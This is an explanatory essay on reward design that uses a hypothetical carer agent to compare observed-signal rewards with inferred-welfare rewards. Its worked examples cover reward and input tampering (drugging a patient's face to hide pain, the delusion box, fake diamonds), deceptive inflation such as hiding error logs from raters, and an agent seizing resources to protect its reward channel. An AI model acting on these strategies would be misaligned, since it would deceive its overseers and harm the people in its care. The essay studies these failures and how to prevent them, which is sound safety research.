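# Rewards on observed signals versus rewards on inferred human welfare

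## The two reward designs and how causal diagrams reveal incentives

Reward design is the choice of what to reward an AI agent for. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores, the designer supplies a function that assigns each outcome a number, called the reward, and the agent searches for behaviour that maximises it. Designers often care about something that can't be measured directly, such as a user's satisfaction or a patient's comfort, so they have to base the reward on something measurable that usually accompanies it. An agent that can change the measurement directly may then do so without improving what the designer cares about.

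Suppose a machine, the carer agent, looks after a person in pain. It can adjust medicine, change a dressing, call a nurse or talk. A camera records the person's face, a microphone picks up groans, and a tablet by the bed collects pain ratings. The simplest design, an observed-signal reward, scores those recordings, so a relaxed face and a low rating earn more. The agent gets the same reward whether the person has stopped hurting or the agent has numbed their face. With an inferred-state reward, part of the system uses the recordings to estimate how the person is actually faring, and the agent's reward depends on that estimate. If the system has information that the face is numb, it should not treat the stillness as a sign of relief.

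Something like the first problem may already exist outside the sickroom. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". Researchers have often proposed the second design as the solution. Whether rewarding inferred welfare instead of visible calm removes the agent's reason to manipulate depends on who does the inferring, what evidence they use, and which parts of that process the agent can influence. Describing these details requires more exact terms than "calm" and "welfare".

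### Hidden states, signals and beliefs

The usual model is the partially observed decision process, in which the world has a state that the agent never sees directly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets it out compactly. Adapted to the carer, it has these parts:

- Wₜ is the welfare state at time t: how well or badly the person is actually faring.
- Oₜ is the observed signal: the expression, words or ratings that reach the machine.
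- Aₜ is the agent's action. The next state follows a transition rule T(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Aₜ).
- hₜ = (O₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) is the history, everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- π(a | hₜ) is the policy, a rule (possibly random) for choosing the next action from the history.
- bₜ(w) is the belief, the probability the agent gives to the state being w after that history.

The agent updates the belief in two steps. It first applies the transition rule to the old belief to predict the person's state after the agent's last action. When the new signal arrives, the agent multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of that signal in that state, then rescales the results to sum to one. Both steps use the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

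In Levine's version, the signal depends only on the state. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let it depend on the last action as well, writing the probability of a signal as O(o | s′, a). They call an action task-focused if it affects the signal only through the state. Any other action affects the signal directly, and an agent can use that direct effect to change what the reward function receives without changing the person's condition.

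Africa and Ting also separate the implemented reward, computed from observations, from the intended reward, which depends on the true state. Nobody can implement the intended reward itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine. The developers can check an answer about rainfall against the record but not an answer about sunshine, so the training objective cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. They likewise have no direct measurements of a person's welfare, so even an inferred-state reward is computed from evidence. The phrase "paying for welfare" hides that step.

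The estimate of W could come from the agent's own belief, the same bₜ that it plans with, or from a separate estimator, a module outside the agent's planning model that turns signals into an estimate of W. The two can disagree even when they receive the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone whose camera and laser-ranging feeds go both to the drone's software and to a human operator. The operator receives every point the laser returns but cannot interpret them, while the software infers the shapes of the objects around it.

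### Causal influence diagrams

Whether an agent gains by manipulating something depends on whether its action can change the thing and whether the thing changes its reward. A causal influence diagram shows these cause-and-effect links. It combines influence diagrams, which decision analysts used from the 1980s to help people choose well, with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used the combination instead to predict what a machine trained on a given objective would do.

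The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead from a node back to itself. Each node is one of three kinds of variable.

- A decision node, usually a square, stands for a choice the agent makes.
- A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for what the agent maximises. It holds a real number and has no arrows leaving it. With several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected sum.
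- A chance node, usually a circle, stands for anything else in the world. *Agent Incentives* uses the name "structure node".

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at its tail may causally affect the one at its head. An arrow into a decision node is instead an information link, often dotted, that shows what the agent knows when it chooses. A variable with no link into the decision is hidden from the agent, though the agent may still guess at it from what it does know.

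In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) work through a small case that resembles the carer's. A system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure, but a fitness tracker supplies a step count. The diagram has a decision node for the recommendation, a utility node for fitness, and chance nodes for activity and step count. Arrows run from activity to step count, and from both activity and the recommendation to fitness. A dotted link from step count to the recommendation shows that the step count informs the choice. The reward in this diagram is fitness itself, whereas the carer's designers cannot directly reward the outcome they want.

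A diagram of this kind shows only which variables can affect which others. The modeller adds numbers by giving each chance and utility node a probability distribution conditional on the nodes that point to it. The decision node gets no distribution in advance because the agent supplies the rule for that node, called a policy. An optimal policy maximises expected utility. Many different sets of numbers fit the same diagram, and the graphical test below uses only the arrows.

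### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is one way its decision affects its utility. A decision usually affects many things at once, so the definition has to isolate the variable in question.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains the incentive with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Going online affects test results both directly and by reducing attendance. If the lecturer would do best to teach in person, we can consider a hypothetical case in which the lecture stays in person and only attendance changes, dropping to what it would have been online. If expected test results change in this case, the lecturer's choice affects results partly through attendance. *Incentives from a causal perspective*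 (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes the same device as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

In symbols, let X be the variable, d an alternative decision, and X_d the value X would have taken under d. Let U(X_d) be the utility when X takes that value while the decision reaches everything else as before. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation that can actually arise and some alternative d satisfy

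E[U(X_d) | situation] ≠ E[U | situation].

Under this definition, an incentive exists only if every optimal policy gains from the route through X. If even one gains nothing from it, the agent doesn't need that route.

Under a weaker notion, value of control, an agent has an incentive on a variable if it would benefit from setting that variable, whether or not it can. By that standard, as Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it has no way to do so. The instrumental control incentive excludes such cases. The lecturer would gain from fewer ill students but has no instrumental control incentive on illness, because no choice of format cures anyone.

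*Agent Incentives* proves that a simple test on the drawing goes with this definition. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X:

decision → … → X → … → utility.

The first half of the proof covers diagrams with no path of arrows from the decision through X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if none leads from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. Either way, the imagined swap has no effect on utility, so the two expectations are equal. For the other half, take any diagram that has such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path, including utility, copy the one before it, and set everything else to zero. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1.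 If X instead took the value it would have had under 0, utility would fall to 0. So at least one set of numbers fits the diagram and produces the incentive.

That second half shows only that some numbers produce an incentive, and a real system may have different numbers. An arrow means that one variable can affect another, but the actual effect may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore state in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but not its presence. A missing path rules out the goal if the diagram is accurate, and finding a path is a reason to check the numbers. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the graph permits one, and that the graph does not show how strong the incentive is.

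*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a content recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. The later opinions therefore lie on a path from the choice of posts to the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to shift them. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but no arrow runs from the choice of posts to those opinions, so the test rules out an incentive to shift them.

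The reward-tampering paper uses a further rule for agents that act more than once. If every path from a variable to the reward runs through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. For example, a carer that asks "where does it hurt?" before picking a drug changes what the person says, but gains from this only because the answer guides the choice of drug.

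The test has two limits. First, it covers what an agent uses as a means to its reward, not side effects. An agent may damage something that lies on no path to its reward because the most rewarding action happens to do so, and Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" to cover that. Second, the result depends on what the modeller takes the agent to be. Carey's example, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a Q-learner, a program that learns to predict the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest prediction. The future state of the world lies on a path if the diagram shows an agent that maximises reward, but not if it shows only the inner step that maximises the prediction, even though the machine and its effects are the same. This matters for inferred-state rewards too. If an estimator has learned to give high scores to actions that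 lead to calm faces later, a diagram that stops at the score will show no path through the person's face, even though the carer will still produce calm faces.

An incentive is a fact about the best available policy. Levine notes that a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward once deployed, particularly in settings unlike its training. The diagrams show what a sufficiently capable maximiser would gain from, but finding out what a given trained system does requires experiments.

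### Tampering and misspecification

The carer's reward can diverge from the person's welfare at several points. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues classify these failures by what the agent interferes with.

Reward-function tampering means interfering with the rule that turns information into reward. One of their examples comes from a version of Super Mario with a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly. In another example, which is hypothetical, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer forges one that replaces its reward function with a version that always gives the maximum reward. A carer that rewrote its own scoring script to give every face full marks would also be tampering with its reward function.

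In reward-input tampering, which the literature calls RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function), the agent corrupts the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In the extreme case, the agent uses a "delusion box" to control everything its reward function receives. The paper models this by giving the observation function its own parameter, which describes how the relevant features of the world appear in the signal. Tampering occurs when the agent pushes that parameter outside the range the designer intended.

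In plain misspecification, the reward rule runs as written on accurate information, without interference, but rewards the wrong thing. For example, if the carer earned reward for every hour the person lay still, it might keep them in bed when they would recover faster by walking, even though its sensors and code were working correctly.

The last two cases overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose the carer tapes a photograph of a smiling face in front of the camera. In one sense the camera works as before, since it shows whatever is in front of it, but the relation between the person's face and the picture has changed. The paper therefore defines input tampering in terms of the features that matter for the task, and allows for harmless variation, such as a robot turning its head. Someone has to decide, without a formula, which features matter and how much variation is harmless. Everitt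 and colleagues treat input tampering as one way of "gaming" a badly specified reward.

Papers also differ in their terminology. Africa and Ting use "wireheading" for interference with the observation channel, while the reward-tampering paper uses it for interference with the reward function's code or output. Africa and Ting also list as ordinary reward hacking a case in which a robot gripper placed itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. By the test of task-relevant features, that looks much more like input tampering. Even so, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a paper on wireheading in agents whose internal rewards have a ceiling, still cites the distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input.

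The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting argue that a badly specified reward calls for a better specification, whereas interference with the measurement calls for an architecture in which the agent does not control its own reward signal. Rewarding inferred welfare instead of observed signals mainly addresses input tampering. It does not by itself stop an agent from editing the code that computes the reward. It also does not settle which welfare standard, written θ, to use when scoring a person's estimated state. The standard might be the person's own preferences, a clinical scale or something else, and a system can infer a state correctly and still score it badly.

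### A carer with three actions

A small example makes the incentives easier to compare. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real patient or system.

An agent knows that a person is suffering and acts once. Afterwards, the person either suffers or does not (W), and either shows visible distress or does not (O). Unless the agent interferes with the signs, visible distress appears with probability 0.9 if the person is suffering and 0.1 if not. The agent can choose one of three actions. Treat removes the cause of the suffering, when it works. Mask hides the signs, for example with a drug that relaxes the facial muscles. Blunt reduces the person's capacity to feel.

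| Action | Chance that suffering ends | Chance of visible distress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.7 | 0.9 if still suffering, 0.1 if not |
| Mask | 0 | 0.05, though the suffering continues |
| Blunt | 0.98, solely by reducing the capacity to feel | 0.9 if still suffering, 0.1 if not |

Three arrows leave the diagram's one decision node, the action. The first leads through the cause of the suffering to W, and Treat works along this route. The second leads through the capacity to feel to W, and Blunt works along this one. The third, which only Mask uses, leads through the channel, meaning the relation between how the person fares and what shows, to O without passing through W. Another arrow runs from W to O because suffering ordinarily produces distress.

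Mask is reward-input tampering because it replaces the 0.9 and 0.1 with a flat 0.05. Blunt is harder to classify. It does not alter the code or the channel and changes the signal only by changing the state, so under Africa and Ting's definition it counts as a task-focused action, like Treat. If the welfare standard considers only whether suffering is present, Blunt succeeds more often than Treat. Most people would still object to Blunt, and the capacity to feel is a good example of what the literature calls a delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

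The diagram still lacks a utility node, and the two designs connect it differently. Under an observed-signal reward, an arrow runs directly from O to utility. Under an inferred-state reward, the arrow into utility comes from a new node, the estimate of W, and θ fixes how that estimate is scored. If a separate estimator sees only the person's face, then of these nodes only O has an arrow into the estimate. If the estimate is the agent's own belief, the action also has an arrow into it, because the agent knows what it did.

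## Why an agent rewarded on visible signals gains by altering them

Suppose the carer earns a reward of 1 if the person shows no visible distress after its action, and 0 otherwise. Two routes lead from the action to that reward. On the route the designer wants, the action changes how the person fares, and the change shows:

action → W → O → reward.

The unwanted route goes through the channel and bypasses W:

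action → channel → O → reward.

The reward function receives only the observed signal O, so it gives the same reward whether the agent makes the person look calm by improving their welfare or by altering the signal directly. The expected reward of an action is the probability that the person looks calm afterwards.

| Action | Chance that suffering ends | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
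| Blunt | 0.98 | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

Mask earns the most, though it is the only action that never ends the suffering. If Treat worked with probability p, it would earn 0.1 + 0.8p. Even a perfect treatment would therefore earn only 0.9, less than Mask, because a comfortable person still looks distressed one time in ten and a masked person only one time in twenty. Mask would earn less than Blunt if distress showed through the mask more than 11.6% of the time, and less than Treat if it showed through more than 34% of the time.

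The swap test for an instrumental control incentive starts from the best action, Mask, and changes one variable at a time to the value it would have had under Treat. If only the channel changes, the face shows the continuing pain and expected reward drops from 0.95 to 0.1, so the agent has an incentive to control the channel. If only W changes, expected reward stays at 0.95, because a masked face is equally calm whether or not the person recovers. So when Mask is available, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the person's suffering, even though the diagram contains a path through it.

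### The delusion box

The best-known abstract model of an agent altering its signals comes from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The paper divides the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between this environment and the agent. Each action combines an ordinary act in the inner environment with a small program for the box to run. The box applies that program to the inner environment's output, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged.

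A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent may not be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume that honest behaviour earns full reward in a world without a box. The agent will use the box at the latest when the lower bound passes the upper one, which happens when

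P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For a carer that expects 0.66 from honest treatment, the threshold is about 0.75. But if honest treatment earns 0.66 whether or not the box exists, the box is worth trying once P exceeds 0.66. Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that exploring can bring P as close to 1 as the agent likes. He also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

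Ring and Orseau ran the same analysis on three agents with other aims. An agent with a goal defined by its observations programs the box to output the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn little about the more complex world behind the box from a program it wrote itself.

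Among the agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it can still see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see it.

### Fake diamonds and shared cameras

Everitt and colleagues built a more concrete case in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. It sees only four squares near it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special square adds a fake diamond to an observed square, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all.

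The agent gets the most reward by visiting the fake-diamond square until all four observed squares show a diamond, and then walking to the goal area. It doesn't need to push anything. In the diagram, the corresponding path runs from the action to the parameter that governs how the world appears, then to the observation and the reward. Everitt and colleagues accordingly state in Claim 6 that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may have" an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. With the numbers used in the gridworld and the carer example, the agent does have an incentive to tamper.

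In the gridworld, the agent and the reward function share one observation, so an agent that covers its view with fake diamonds can no longer see the board. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to tamper, since the agent may need the lost information for later actions. The incentive is stronger if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can corrupt that camera and keep its own view clear.

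In a two-round version of the carer example, sharing a camera only delays masking, and only if emergencies are fairly common. Leaving Blunt aside, suppose an emergency develops after the first action with probability q. A carer that sees the emergency in the person's face calls a nurse and loses nothing, while one that misses it earns nothing in the second round. With one shared camera, masking in both rounds earns 0.95 + 0.95(1 − q), while treating first and masking second earns 0.66 + 0.95. Masking from the start is better when q is below about 0.31. Above that, the carer treats first, which keeps the face readable while it needs the information, and masks in the last round. With separate cameras, it masks in both rounds whatever q is.

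### When the sensor is a person

Many reward signals come from people, and the carer can influence people in ways it can't influence cameras, raising its reward without relieving any pain. It could suppress complaints by moving the tablet out of reach, or by following every groan with an unpleasant procedure until the patient stops groaning. It could falsely tell a relative who fills in the ratings that the patient had a good night. It could also change how the patient expresses distress, such as by coaching them to smile through it.

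A thoughtful rater might see through some of this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a rater in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns a reward from their choices. The rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever episode has the higher expected value under that belief. The training algorithm, however, assumes that the rater saw everything.

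Let G be the true value of an episode and G_obs the value the rater would expect from what they can see. If the algorithm has unlimited comparisons and the state fully determines the observations, it learns G_obs up to a constant. The agent therefore maximises how good its work looks to a rater who is sincerely trying to judge how good it is.

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each episode:

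- The overestimation error, E⁺, is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise.
- The underestimation error, E⁻, is G − G_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise.

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimation error but actually performs worse. Waking a sleeping patient every hour to record a low pain score would be overjustification, because it gives the rater better information but leaves the patient worse off.

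Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by appearances, but not in truth, with one that is best in truth, but not by appearances. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The core of the reasoning is short. For any policy,

average G_obs = average G + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher average G_obs but a lower average G than the policy that is actually best. The difference E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger on average, so either E⁺ rose or E⁻ fell. The change is called deceptive inflation if E⁺ and G_obs both rose, and overjustification if E⁻ and G both fell.

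A software example illustrates each failure. In the first, an agent has to install a package and can redirect error messages away from the log the rater reads. A silent log could then mean that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater trusts the agent enough to think hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of trust at which the agent's behaviour should switch, and simulated training matched the prediction in every case in the first example and all but four in the second.

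The theorem requires deterministic observations, so it does not directly cover the carer, whose patient's face is a noisy sign. It also excludes agents that report directly on their own work, such as an asset manager that tells its client the portfolio is growing when it isn't. Real assistants do report on their own work, so the model understates their opportunities to mislead. The gap between appearance and truth disappears if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

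A more practical repair is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater could see and would have believed, which can correct a misreading of the feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four settings where ordinary training had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback was still ambiguous there. In the failed case, a successful installation looked the same to the rater with or without error-hiding, so the comparisons determined only an average value for the two outcomes. A reward that greatly overvalued success with hidden errors fitted the feedback just as well as the true one, and modelling the rater's beliefs could not supply the missing information.

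### Can the agent learn what the reward stands for?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues against expecting a clever agent to work out the point of its reward. For example, if high reward has always coincided with a comfortable patient, a designer might hope the agent will conclude that comfort earns the reward.

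In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that perfectly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. On the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that the agent can form two hypotheses. Reward could equal the number on the box, which he calls the distal model, or the number the camera picks up, which he calls the proximal model. Both fit the past equally well because the two numbers have always been the same.

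The agent can test the hypotheses with an experiment. In an essay in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe the agent putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper. Because reward reaches the agent only through the camera, no experiment of this kind could favour the box. After the experiment, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera picks up.

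Cohen lists the assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. It is able to secure control of the channel.

Whether assumption 3 holds depends heavily on the task. Cohen expects it to fail for a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores simulated games. But a carer that already has to understand cameras, drugs and nurses needs little extra to represent the proximal model. Assumption 1 can also fail, and Cohen accepts that a system could do some narrow tasks well without reasoning about reward. The value of testing depends on how far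 ahead the agent looks. If one model seems a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter, a rational agent won't test them. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks assumption 2, but he doubts that ordinary progress would produce one by accident.

Designers could also try to teach the agent the difference by covering the box themselves during training and pressing a button that means "this is not your real reward". Cohen replies that the proximal model needs only a small change, defining reward as what the camera picks up while nobody is pressing the button. He thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such lessons could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it.

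The carer's position is worse than in the magic box example, because a face is an imperfect sign of welfare. Suppose the carer treats a series of patients, sees each face and receives the usual reward. With these numbers, face and welfare agree in 90% of cases, so a reward that tracked welfare would match the face 90% of the time. The reward matches the face every time, so each case multiplies the odds in favour of the face by 1/0.9. A carer that began 99% sure that the reward was for welfare would reach even odds after 44 patients, without masking anyone. The reward data can separate the two hypotheses before the agent interferes only if the signal is noisy, and they then favour the hypothesis that the reward is for the signal.

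Cohen and Hutter also argue that a sufficiently powerful agent would keep using more energy to protect its camera from threats, including human interference, until none was left for people to live on. Ring and Orseau found a related result for a special case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code, but only with a program that sets the reward to zero. With a delusion box available, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own code. These conclusions require much more than an incentive to tamper. Cohen and Hutter assume an agent that plans over the long term, could in principle gain that much power, and would beat humans in a contest for it. A bedside system that acts once meets none of these conditions but still has an incentive to mask pain.

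### Tampering that pays under every belief

Better knowledge of the patient doesn't remove the incentive either. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a general version of this as part of a result about agents that should accept correction and shutdown. He considers a partially observed decision process with a special action, REWIRE, that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant c. The constant is more than twice the largest genuine reward. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, so rewiring is worth

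c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

An agent that never tampers earns less than c at every step, so its total reward is smaller. Delaying the tampering also lowers the total, because the agent earns less than c at each step of the delay. REWIRE has the same value in every hidden state, so it is the best action whatever the agent believes about the state.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about c. Tampering must be available, certain and permanent, and it must yield more reward than any honest success could. (This step only requires c to exceed the largest genuine reward; Nayebi uses the factor of two in another part of the proof.) A designer can make the assumption false by capping the reward at a level that honest work can reach. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, no reward can be more than twice a genuine reward of 1.

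A cap does not stop the carer from masking, however. Without masking, the chance of a calm face is 0.1 if the person is suffering and 0.9 if they are well, so the expected reward cannot exceed 0.9, whatever the carer believes the person's condition will be afterwards. Masking gives an expected reward of 0.95 in every case. A carer that knew its patient was comfortable would still drug their face, to cut the chance of visible distress from 0.1 to 0.05. In the original example the carer knows that the person is suffering, but the observed-signal reward does not depend on that knowledge.

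## Rewarding the agent's belief about a person's welfare

Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions to make an agent's reward depend on what it knows. Ideally, he writes, an agent's utility would depend on the actual state of its environment, but nobody can compute that. Designers usually base utility on observations instead, which gives the agent a reason to use Ring and Orseau's delusion box. In Hibbard's alternative, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model.

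Hibbard illustrates the idea with his dogs. He can't see them but is confident they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them inaccurate. Watching a film changes what he sees but not those beliefs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

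In symbols, let h be the history of actions and observations, q the learned model, and z one possible course of the hidden states. The utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

The agent scores each way the hidden world might have gone, weights each score by the probability of that possibility given the history, and adds up the results. The history must include the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent could not account for having blocked its own view.

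The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function starts as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent later matches this description to something in the model, but the match can fail. Hibbard accepts that his approach will not work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know enough to write usable descriptions.

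He supports the proposal with two small examples. In the first, three hidden on/off variables run through a cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations. Once it has learned the model, it predicts that overwriting them would make its guesses worse, so it doesn't. In the second example, the agent guesses the next value of a visible variable that takes a new random value every four steps. It earns an average of 0.875 per step with a clear view, but only 0.5 with an overwritten one.

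These agents avoid obscuring their observations because they need the information for their next guess. Hibbard notes that an agent in a deterministic environment no longer needs it once it has learned the environment. A carer that acts only once does not need it either, because it has no later decision to make. If such a carer still has no reason to mask the signal, that must be because of how its reward depends on the signal.

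### Why altering the signal gains nothing

Everitt and colleagues generalise Hibbard's idea as belief-based rewards. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input instead of the observation. This belief state may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. To choose a policy, the agent uses its current model to simulate the beliefs it would later hold under each policy, applies its current reward function to them, and picks the policy with the highest average reward. The agent still needs observations to keep its beliefs in line with the world.

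A belief-based reward is computed from the same probabilities that the agent uses to plan. It is easy to confuse with a reward on the true welfare state W, which nobody can build, and with a reward on the output of a separate estimator, which may lack information about what the agent did.

Let u(w) be the score that the welfare standard gives to state w. Suppose the reward is the average of these scores, weighted by the agent's belief after it has taken action a and seen signal o. Such a reward is linear in the belief. Before the signal arrives, the expected reward of the action is

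Σ_o P(o | a) × Σ_w P(w | a, o) × u(w)

= Σ_w u(w) × Σ_o P(w, o | a)

= Σ_w u(w) × P(w | a)

= E[u(W) | a].

The first line averages the reward over the signals that might arrive. The second uses the fact that P(o | a) × P(w | a, o) is the joint probability of the state and the signal. Summing over all signals leaves only the probability of the state given the action, so an action that changes the signal without changing W has no effect on the expected reward.

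The carer's numbers show the cancellation. Let u be 1 if the person is not suffering and 0 if they are. After Treat, the person looks calm with probability 0.66, and the carer's belief that they are well rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. With probability 0.34 they look distressed, and the belief falls to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.206. The average is 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, which is the chance that Treat works. After Mask, the carer knows that the suffering continues, so its belief is 0 whatever the face looks like. (Blunt would score 0.98, because this u counts only the absence of suffering.)

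For comparison, a separate estimator receives only the face and assumes an ordinary patient who has had Treat. It assigns 0.955 to every calm face and 0.206 to every distressed one.

| Source of the reward | Treat | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| True state W (nobody can build this) | 0.70 | 0 |
| The agent's own belief | 0.70 | 0 |
| A separate estimator that receives only the face | 0.70 | 0.917 |

The linear formula predates the debate about tampering. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) used it to turn a partially observed problem into a fully observed one whose states are beliefs. They concede that this looks like rewarding an agent just for believing that all is well. They answer that the agent forms its belief with a correct model, so the belief gives the true probability of each state and the formula gives the true expected reward.

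They also show that when an agent has more decisions to make, the best total reward it can achieve is a convex function of its belief. Because the function curves upwards, the agent does at least as well on average with more information as with less. A carer that will act again therefore gains nothing by masking a face and may lose information it needs, such as the signs of an emergency.

A reward function that took the full history of actions and observations as input could give the same rewards, since a belief contains no more information than the history it summarises. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, such a function could reward only one approved course of behaviour, which in their gridworld would be to move one step up, move one step to the right, and stop. But a designer who already knew the right behaviour could program it directly.

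### What the causal diagram leaves open

The derivation depends on the numbers inside the belief, and a causal influence diagram does not contain them. Everitt and colleagues leave the observations out of their main diagrams of belief-based agents to keep them simple. The full model in their appendix restores them, and it contains this path:

action → channel → O → belief → reward.

An observed-signal reward has the same path with one fewer node. By the graphical test, the diagram therefore still admits an instrumental control incentive on the channel.

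The swap test even finds such an incentive when run with actual numbers. The test starts from Treat, the better of the two actions, and changes only the channel to what it would have been under Mask. The face now looks calm 95% of the time, but the belief update still takes Treat as its input and so processes the face as unmasked. Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 0.917, the same reward that Mask earns under the separate estimator. The carer cannot produce this combination, because whenever it masks, its belief update takes Mask as its input. The diagram has arrows into the belief from both the signal and the action, but it can't show that, with a correct update, the information about the action cancels the gain from the altered signal.

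The hypothetical case points to a real danger. Suppose a drug works 70% of the time and also relaxes the face, but the carer's model omits the second effect. A carer that plans with this model expects a reward of 0.70 and sees no added advantage in the drug. But the belief-based reward it receives averages 0.917 until the model learns about the effect on the face. A system that learned by trial and error, repeating whatever had earned reward, would come to favour the drug for that effect. The protection therefore depends on how the agent chooses its actions as well as on what its reward function takes as input.

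### When the agent's model can change

A carer could also try to change its beliefs directly, by editing its predictive model to predict that every patient is well. Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive to do this by having the agent score future situations with its current model. If the carer plans to corrupt its future model, the current one still predicts a patient in pain, so the plan scores badly.

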